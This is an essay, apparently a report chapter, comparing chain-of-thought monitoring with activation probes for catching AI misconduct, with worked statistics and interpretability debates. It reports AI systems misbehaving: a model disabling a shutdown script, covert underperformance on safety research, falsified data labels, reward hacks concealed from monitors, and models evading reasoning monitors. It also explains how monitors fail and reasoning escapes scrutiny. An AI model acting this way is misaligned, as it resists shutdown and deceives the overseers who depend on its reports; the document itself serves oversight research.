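Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain misconduct, and each monitor misses 30% of those cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. The text monitor catches 70 cases and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 140 per case caught. Adding the internal monitor catches 10 or 11 more cases but raises about 9,900 more false alarms, or over 900 per extra case. That ratio would be lower if the monitors' false alarms overlapped, but it would still be high.

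The operator could instead act only when both monitors flag a case. This would cut false alarms to about 100, but it would catch only 59.5% of misconduct, less than the text monitor catches alone. The rule may suit an operator with too many alerts to review, but it is no use as a fallback because it discards every case that only the internal monitor flagged.

A fair test also has to consider other uses of the same reviewers' time. The operator could instead lower the text monitor's threshold, which would raise more alarms and also catch more misconduct. The internal monitor is worth adding only if the two monitors together catch more misconduct than the text monitor would alone at the same total number of false alarms.

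### Choosing a fallback

These calculations imply that a developer should judge a fallback by its catch rate on the cases the text monitor misses, because its overall catch rate can be misleading. Suppose the text monitor misses 300 of 1,000 cases of misconduct. One internal monitor catches 800 of the 1,000, but only 120 of those 300. Another catches 400 of the 1,000, including 180 of the 300. The second catches half as many cases overall but is the better backup, provided the two raise similar numbers of additional false alarms. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that text classifiers did about as well as their probes, but that result does not show whether the two kinds of detector missed the same cases.

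To measure this catch rate, researchers need cases of misconduct that they know about but the text monitor misses. If they find cases by reading suspicious traces, they will mostly get ones that a text monitor can already catch. They need another way to establish what the model did, such as planting the flaw themselves.

The share of the text monitor's misses that the internal monitor catches can also change as written reasoning degrades, even if the internal monitor stays the same. In the earlier example of two monitors with 30% miss rates and a correlation of 0.5, the text monitor misses 300 of 1,000 cases. The internal monitor catches 105 of those 300 (35%) and 595 of the 700 that the text monitor catches (85%). If models wrote less and the text monitor missed another 300 cases, typical of those it used to catch, the internal monitor would still catch about 255 of them. It would then catch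 about 60% of the text monitor's misses, and the pair would miss about 240 cases, compared with 600 for the text monitor alone.

In this favourable scenario, internal inspection is a modest backup today and becomes a valuable one later. This assumes that models stop writing down their reasoning without their internal computation also becoming harder to read. If training taught them to conceal misconduct in both places, the internal monitor would also struggle with the newly missed cases, and the catch rate could stay at 35% or fall.

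## The case that internal inspection cannot carry that load

An internal monitor is a useful backup only if it catches misconduct that the text monitor misses, and some leading experts on these tools doubt that it can do so reliably. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued this in May 2025. He used to think that interpretability might be the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, but he now expects no current research on internals or behaviour to provide them for AI far smarter than people.

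Nanda argues that people make an isolated demand for rigour when they reject behavioural tests because a model could fool them, but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. He once shared their view, which has a reasonable basis. A deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read, but faking its own computation should be much harder.

### Why a clean reading proves little

Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons (the individual units in a layer) by overlapping the concepts, which researchers call superposition. The tools that try to separate these concepts leave part of the activations unexplained. Nanda thinks that models also contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their tidier structure. He guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but isn't sure. Most of the best results come from small or older models. A capable model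 might also learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool can't read it. Researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check a tool's reading against.

These problems matter most to someone trying to show that a model is safe. If a tool finds a deceptive plan, other evidence can confirm it, but if it finds nothing, the tool may simply have missed the plan. Let p be an auditor's initial estimate that a model is deceptive, m the share of deceptive models the tool misses, and f the share of honest models it wrongly flags. Then:

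P(deceptive | no flag) = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and tests it with a tool that misses 30% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A flag raises the probability of deception to about 89%, while a clean result lowers it to about 3.3%. For a clean result to lower it to 0.1%, the tool would have to miss fewer than 1 in 100 deceptive models. The auditor would also need to know the tool's miss rate for deceptive models more capable than any yet studied.

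Nanda says that a failure to find misalignment tells us little. This seems slightly too strong, since in the example a clean result from a mediocre tool still cut the estimated risk by two thirds. But that reduction holds only if the auditor has the miss rate roughly right, and Nanda doubts that good results will carry over to new settings. Asked about an early deception probe with high reported accuracy, he said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

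In reply to Nanda, one participant suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part. Another answered that explanations so far accounted for perhaps 20–50% of even the small parts of models they addressed. Nanda added that 99.9% might not be enough, because a superintelligence could hide something in the remaining 0.1%.

### Holding text to the same standard

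Nanda still wants developers to use these tools. Henry quotes him as saying that if a method "has some signal and is de-correlated, then it adds value", even if it misses a lot. Nanda prefers to run low-compute probes first and have them trigger a check that uses more compute, such as a language model that reads the chain of thought. Researchers could also use internal tools to find possible explanations for a model's strange behavior, then test those explanations by other means.

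This answers much of the objection from unreliability, because a backup only has to find some of what the first monitor misses without raising too many false alarms. It doesn't have to certify that a model is safe. Nanda's demand for equal standards also applies to written reasoning. When he wrote, he considered reading the chain of thought an easier win than interpretability, but the chain of thought has since become weaker evidence, as the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns. An internal tool can therefore become a better use of effort even if its error rate stays the same.

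Another response to Nanda gives a reason to expect that reading a model's text will work less well in deployment than in research. Developers put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into the personas of their model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Asking a model about its hidden goals may therefore work on a model organism but fail on a commercial model trained to say nice things. Internal readings may hold up better if training has not also optimized against them.

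A researcher in AI control, which studies how to get useful work from models that might be untrustworthy, agreed with most of Nanda's case but thought it relied too much on the chain of thought. That researcher's group designs safeguards assuming that nobody can read the model's reasoning. After detecting a scheming model, a developer may still have to persuade other people that it is scheming, or use it safely, and internal evidence doesn't obviously help with either.

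### What Google DeepMind gave up and what it kept

Over the year to December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal, although it still considers it worth pursuing as one bet among several. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, gives the reasons. The team had found progress disappointing and judged that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. It had also cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, because simpler tools often did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

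In a companion piece, Google DeepMind explains why long reasoning is hard to analyse. Most mechanistic methods analyse a single forward pass, but a reasoning model makes thousands, and the software draws a token at random after each one. If a researcher changes one sentence, the reasoning that follows may be entirely different, which makes it hard to isolate that sentence's effect. Editing the text can also put the model in a situation it would never have reached on its own.

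The team considers this tractable. In one method it supervised, the model continues its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. The difference in the rate of correct answers between the two sets shows how much the sentence matters. In principle, researchers could then examine the activations at the few steps that matter most, though the team says it does not yet know how to choose those steps without losing important information.

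The team keeps any method that works on a concrete test. It starts with the simplest ones, including prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while the model runs. The team measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Henry recounts, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on contrasting prompts, one describing a scenario as fictional and the other as real, and steered the model away from the difference. Some of these steering directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8 or 9%, though most settings gave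 between 0 and 5%. Random directions had no such effect. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that the ambitious programme of reverse engineering had contributed nothing to this result.

The audit supports a more modest use of internals than detecting hidden thoughts. Sonnet usually wrote down its suspicion, so the text had already revealed the problem. Steering let the researchers estimate how the model might behave without that suspicion. Google DeepMind notes that the steering direction might itself contain concepts related to misalignment and so have caused the bad behaviour, though it thinks this unlikely.

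Another investigation needed only plain text. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of math problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The team no longer believes that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

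A tool can also do well on a proxy task without serving its purpose. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark full of them but fail to catch a strategic liar. The team recommends checking regularly for this problem, but that is difficult when researchers have few confirmed examples of real deception.

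The team also changed its goal for interpretability. It now wants to explain particular incidents rather than prove that a model is aligned. For example, it might investigate whether a model that put a security flaw in monitoring code was scheming or confused. This avoids having to prove the absence of misalignment across the whole model. It also partly answers the control researcher, because a developer would need a careful account of one incident, backed by several kinds of evidence, to convince others.

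### Potts on text and internals

Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, describes an uneasy relationship between interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring. At a July 2026 workshop on monitorability, he found that participants generally hoped interpretability would improve or complement the reading of reasoning traces. But their main concern was to keep reasoning in the text, and some even proposed banning recurrent architectures, which can reason at length without producing tokens.

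Potts thinks this effort has an unreachable goal. The model does rich computation in every forward pass, including the one that processes the prompt before the model writes anything, so some reasoning will always stay internal. He also doubts that developers will preserve readable text if it starts to reduce performance, because they adopted chains of thought to make models more capable, and the transparency was a lucky side effect.

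Potts was surprised that the other participants knew about misleading traces but were not especially worried, because today's models are bad at that kind of deceit. They also expected AI to improve quickly, so it is risky to rely on models staying bad at it. Potts concludes that monitoring will have to include internal states, though he admits that this is a predictable conclusion for someone in his field. He is not confident that existing interpretability tools will be good enough.

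Potts argues that a complete monitor needs information from inside the model, and Nanda argues that nobody should expect the available tools to extract it reliably. They can both be right. The hard case for both views is a model that works something out without writing it down and represents it in a form that no current tool recognises.

Potts also wondered whether reading the chain of thought would have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and bet that their traces contained a detailed record of what they did. OpenAI's later statement that its current monitor would have flagged the attack supports him. The incident is therefore weak evidence that text monitoring has already failed, though a more capable agent might write less in its chain of thought.

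### Objections in principle

Nanda's objections are mostly about what the tools can do. One critic who replied to him rejected the search for bad thoughts on principle, because an AI can behave in ways people would hate without having a hostile thought. A detector built to find malice would miss an AI that took away people's freedom because it believed this was good for them, or one that harmed them as a side effect of trying to be helpful.

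That is a good argument against monitoring only for malice. It has less force against reading activations in general, because a monitor could look for a plan to disable oversight or an expectation that users would object. It applies equally to text, because a monitor searching for ill will would find none in a trace full of sincere good intentions. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer written reasoning.

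People define deception by what an agent believes and intends, but activations are steps in a computation, and it isn't clear how to translate from one to the other. Lewis Smith, a member of Nanda's team, warns that anyone who hopes to use interpretability against strategic deception probably has to solve this problem first. A probe trained on examples labelled "deceptive" may learn something else those examples share, such as fiction or role-play.

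One possible answer is to identify what a model takes to be true and flag cases where it states the opposite. If researchers can do this, they could catch deliberate lies without a full theory of the model's intentions. They would still miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

### A dispute about how tangled networks are

The sceptics still build and use internal tools. Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he considers boring but effective. Lindsey's announced change of priorities at Anthropic was a similar move. The disagreement is mainly about how much a safety case should rest on these tools.

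In 2026, however, Cammarata disputed one of the sceptics' premises. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and says people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry notes, however, that these figures come from preliminary audits and that Goodfire has not begun full ones at the largest scale.

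Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promoted the word "John" on questions about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels, which explains why it was active for two seemingly unrelated topics. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

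*Media Monitor* reports that Potts considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. His figure differs from Cammarata's "most neurons" partly because they count different things as understanding. Someone may be able to label each neuron and still not know how the neurons combine to produce a decision.

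That combination is harder to follow in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on a token for its predictions to stay nearly as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Readable neurons would remove one source of error from internal monitoring, but the monitor would still have to work out what thousands of them compute together on each token.

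## How unreliable written reasoning has become

Few people on either side of the argument over internal tools think that written reasoning is a complete record. They differ over how much worse it has become. That depends on what is going wrong, because a chain of thought can fail in several ways:

- The model writes out its reasoning but leaves out something that influenced the answer.
- The model needs less text, so it writes little or nothing.
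- The wording drifts away from ordinary English.
- Training shapes the text, or teaches the model to shape it.
- The architecture lets the model reason in vectors instead of words.

A better monitor might cope with strange wording, but it can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

### Influences the text leaves out

Researchers first measured what written reasoning leaves out by putting hints in prompts. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed models several example questions before the real one, and arranged the options so that the correct answer to every example was (A). The models chose (A) more often on the real question and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. These models came before developers began training models to reason at length.

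In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked reasoning models each question with and without a hint. Among the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

A March 2026 study of open-weight models checked the final answer as well as the reasoning. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither contained an acknowledgement of the hint. This suggests that a monitor should read both. It doesn't show that models had become more open about using hints, because the study tested different models and accepted an acknowledgement in either place.

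OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the same problem in a test on health questions where a patient's opinion can sway the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

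### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI tested Astra on Guan and colleagues' test suite, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI gave the monitor only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and outputs, or everything.

On average, Astra scored below Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought. It also generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does. It scored higher when the monitor saw only its actions, but some of that gain means little. On one test, for example, Sol's lower score came mostly from two cases the monitor missed.

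Most of the decline in the chain-of-thought scores came from Astra writing less. OpenAI had found in December 2025 that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor. Astra's were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on the patient-opinion test and on one about destructive actions.

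Matching traces by length helps identify the cause, but a deployed monitor has to work with traces of whatever length the model writes. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote far less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

This decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved equally often and false alarms were negligible, the monitor's catch rate for Astra was only 47% (34/73) of its rate for Sol. A drop that large seems unlikely, because serious misbehaviour in this test meant things like deleting data without permission, which the monitor can see in the model's actions. For subtler misconduct,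 a fall in flags would be weaker evidence of better alignment.

OpenAI deployed Astra anyway, mainly because its alignment tests had gone well. The company says similar declines in future models would probably soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept further losses beyond some limit, which the card does not specify, without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. Activation monitoring is one of the alternatives it says it is investigating.

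### Solving problems without writing

Astra also needs less text than earlier models. Before its release, UK AISI gave it competition mathematics problems and required an answer without any written reasoning. Astra's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person takes on problems that the model solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because similar problems may have appeared in Astra's training data.

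Anthropic has found a large improvement in the same ability in Claude Mythos 5.2, so the evidence for the trend is not limited to this one comparison. The trend also fits the wider decline in monitorability that Taylor and colleagues reported in December.

A model that can solve a half-hour mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning may still need to write to plan half an hour of sabotage. An agent has to react to what its tools return, which mathematics problems don't test. AISI couldn't complete its agentic tests of Astra's monitorability. Still, the necessity argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing, and that set is shrinking.

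In November, OpenAI researchers studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Che and colleagues, 2026). They tracked two stand-ins for monitorability: no-CoT capability, or how well a model performs without written reasoning, and CoT controllability, or how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. They found that no-CoT capability improves with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before later training teaches it to reason.

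Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Better prediction would plausibly bring more silent reasoning, because people rarely write down everything they work out. A textbook may state a problem and then give the answer without the steps, and to predict that answer well, a model has to work it out within a forward pass. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that prediction ability and silent reasoning are strongly correlated, and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has.

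If that relationship holds, developers can't protect written reasoning just by leaving it alone during later training. Better pretraining, one of the main ways they improve models, would keep reducing how much a model needs to write. Developers would have to give up some capability to stop this, and Potts doubts they will.

### Control over the text

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models did badly on its controllability tests even when they knew that someone was monitoring them. The tests come from CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words.

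Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models at similar lengths. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In UK AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, though Astra's shorter reasoning may explain part of that gap.

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The question required only a remembered fact, so Astra may have had no reasoning to hide. In another example, Astra had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. It did so, and the calculation was still easy to follow.

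OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. When OpenAI told it to escape detection, Astra evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought much more often than Sol did, but not on tasks that required long written reasoning.

Astra may not be the model with the most control over its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reported in October that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had stronger control than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released it because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. Part of the apparent jump in 2026 may therefore come from researchers starting to measure control, although the difference between OpenAI's own models is real.

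### Stranger wording

UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand it, but it contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Some of these, such as the names of categories in OpenAI's policies, would probably make sense to a reader with the right context. AISI also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of long tasks.

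Vague wording can be as much of a problem as private shorthand. On coding tasks that the model can't complete honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as a way past the restriction. Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules. A monitor might flag Sol's description but accept Astra's. OpenAI says Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment, but it fits a rise in motivated reasoning, in which the model persuades itself that the shortcut is acceptable.

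Outside testers may not see a model's raw reasoning at all. OpenAI gives users summaries instead, and in AISI's tests up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

The drift in wording is the least serious change so far. Astra still writes a great deal in its reasoning, including things a scheming model would presumably hide. Apollo Research found that in 41.1% of samples Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort.

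### Covert underperformance

Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to detect without written reasoning, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that lacks the skill. In one reported case, Astra covertly underperformed on AI safety research, and its chain of thought usually showed no decision to underperform.

The decision to underperform could be missing from the chain of thought for at least two reasons. Astra may have made it without writing it down, which its ability to work without a chain of thought would make easier. Or it may never have made that decision, and done poor work for an ordinary reason such as misunderstanding the task. A chain of thought that doesn't mention underperforming is equally consistent with both explanations.

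Reading the model's activations might help to tell them apart if an intention to underperform leaves a recognisable trace there. OpenAI's monitorability tests could not do this because all of their monitors used only text and actions.

Other tests found little misconduct by Astra in safety research. UK AISI saw no sabotage when nothing in the prompt called for it. In Apollo's simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But because Astra often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had little time for testing, Apollo did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence either way.

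### How training shapes the text

OpenAI's case for trusting the chain of thought has depended on not training it directly. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users because showing it would have put OpenAI under pressure to supervise it.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small experimental run in which the training process had access to the model's thoughts and could reward them. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Direct pressure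 on the thoughts is therefore a likely cause of the rise in unmentioned hacks, though Google did not use the small run in any production model.

Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

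OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But scoring only the output is not completely safe either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways it can change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look harmless too. Second, each token depends on the ones before it, so harmless-looking reasoning may make a harmless-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

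Agents make it harder to keep supervised output separate from unsupervised reasoning. Pachocki points out that a modern model mixes its reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and calls to tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges.

The November study by Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase CoT controllability. In Astra, controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI was still investigating why when it released Astra, but had noticed that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability.

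Training might also repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for a chain of thought C and an output Y is:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought. An empty chain scores zero. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to evade one.

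They tested it on three model organisms whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. But the objective might not fix the kind of omission that OpenAI saw on the patient-opinion test, because a chain of thought that gives a convincing but false reason for an answer still predicts the answer very well.

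### Reasoning in vectors

All of these failures can occur in a model that has to pass its results between steps as tokens. Latent reasoning removes that requirement. The model feeds the last layer's vector directly into the next step instead of turning it into a token, and it can repeat this many times before it writes a word.

A vector can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 80,000 bits. A model that reasoned in vectors probably wouldn't use all of that capacity, but it would no longer have to put its intermediate results into words. A text monitor would have nothing to read during those steps, and it is uncertain whether today's internal tools could interpret the vectors.

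A looped transformer is a milder change. It runs some or all of its layers more than once before producing each token. If a 60-layer model runs all of its layers twice, the computation between one token and the next is 120 layers deep. If it instead passes vectors through 1,000 latent steps, the computation could be 60,000 layers deep with no written tokens in between. Looping therefore increases how much a model can compute without writing tokens, but the model still has to write them to carry out a long chain of reasoning.

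### The dispute over Astra's design

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in Astra that improved its performance and may have made its thinking less transparent. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI disputed the report, saying that Astra was not thinking in a hidden layer. OpenAI said the model does write out its reasoning less often than earlier ones, but that it had not intended this. Others took the report to mean that Astra is a looped transformer, and draganover cites it as an example of how architecture can add to the effect of lower perplexity.

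Astra's architecture could have helped it to reason silently, even if it had no effect on how well the model controls its CoT. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not account for the rise in Astra's CoT controllability. It does not say the same about no-CoT capability, which Wang and colleagues later found to improve with some architectural changes.

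Pachocki estimates that Astra's serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra cannot be doing long stretches of latent reasoning, though it could still be doing a modest amount of looping.

The dispute drew attention partly because of Pachocki's involvement. He co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to measure and report monitorability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI reported the decline in considerable detail on the day it released the model, but it has not settled how much of the decline came from better pretraining and how much from the design. If the design was responsible, OpenAI could reverse the decline in a later model by accepting somewhat lower performance. If better pretraining was responsible, other developers should expect the same decline as their models improve, whatever architecture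 they choose.

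## Probes: classifiers trained on activations

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations from labelled examples. They are the most mature tool for reading a model's internals. A probe doesn't change the model and uses activations the model already computes, so running one adds very little computation. Google DeepMind already uses probes in Gemini, but to detect dangerous requests from users rather than misconduct by the model.

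### How a linear probe scores an activation

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation for one token at one layer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The total inside the brackets is the score. The sigmoid function σ converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of zero becoming 0.5. In a large model n is in the thousands, but three numbers are enough to show the method.

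Suppose researchers have recorded two honest answers, with activations (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and two deceptive ones, with activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 2). The honest answers average (1, 1, 1) and the deceptive ones (3, 0, 1). The simplest way to get weights is to subtract the honest average from the deceptive one, which gives w = (2, −1, 0). The third number varies a lot from answer to answer, but its average is the same in both groups, so it gets no weight. Setting b to −3.5 gives a score of zero to the point halfway between the two averages. A new answer with the activation (2, −1, 5) then scores

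(2 × 2) + (−1 × −1) + (0 × 5) − 3.5 = 1.5

and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives an 82% probability of deception.

This is the difference-of-means method. The main alternative, logistic regression, adjusts the weights step by step to minimise a loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The label y is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one. Each example changes the weights in proportion to (y − p)x. For instance, the probe gives the honest answer (1, 0, 2) a 0.18 probability of being deceptive, so training on it subtracts a small multiple of 0.18 × (1, 0, 2) from the weights. The last term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could otherwise separate the two groups by coincidence.

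Neither logistic regression nor difference of means is always better. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared them on a small Llama model. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better, while difference of means gave better directions for steering the model. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, the pattern reversed.

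### Where the labels come from

The two groups of examples should differ only in the property the probe is meant to detect. Most later work on deception builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research that used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Bajwa and Poesio reuse its design. The examples in each pair are identical except for the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), which tells the model to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the researchers insert the start of a true statement as the reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They cut the statement's last five words so that the model could still finish it honestly or deceptively.

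The probe uses only the activations over the reply, because the system prompt explicitly contains the label. The reply's words are identical in both versions, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. Apollo's researchers took this difference to represent an intention to deceive.

They then tested their probes in quite different situations, including one where a model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms in a safety test. Logistic regression was the best method for distinguishing deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception, but the methods performed about equally well at distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones.

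Researchers almost always write a probe's training data or have a model generate it, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026). The amount they need depends on the concept. In the paper's experiments, reducing the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for probes that detect harmful or high-stakes requests, but by up to 0.21 for probes that detect a concept labelled "instruction".

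The largest dataset so far, from the research organisation FAR.AI, contains 163,016 transcripts (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026, *Telling FIBS*). It labels "knowing falsehoods" instead of deception, which avoids the need to judge intentions. For nearly all of these falsehoods, the transcript itself shows that the statement is false, for example because the assistant misreports what a tool returned. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the reply is true, so an assistant that lied and then admits it counts as honest.

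The follow-up question also helps when the probe is in use. Researchers insert "Yes" and "No" as alternative replies and subtract one probe score from the other, which removes whatever the topic or setting contributed to both. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a second goal, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. Performance was still rising when the researchers ran out of training data.

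### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually train a separate probe at each layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC on held-out examples. The best probe tends to come from a layer near the middle of the model. This is roughly where one would expect to find a general concept, because early layers are still closely tied to individual words and late layers to the choice of the next token.

The procedure can pick a poor layer if the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that it would have picked layers 4 and 5 for two of Apollo's probes. They instead followed Apollo and chose layers by performance on a separate role-play dataset, which led to layers 22 and 36. An early layer may score best because the training examples differ in some simple way that is easy to detect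 there.

Reading several layers avoids relying on a single layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues took activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. On Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, averaging separate linear probes gave an AUROC of 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, while two designs that combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. The gap was much smaller on the other large models.

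### From tokens to a whole transcript

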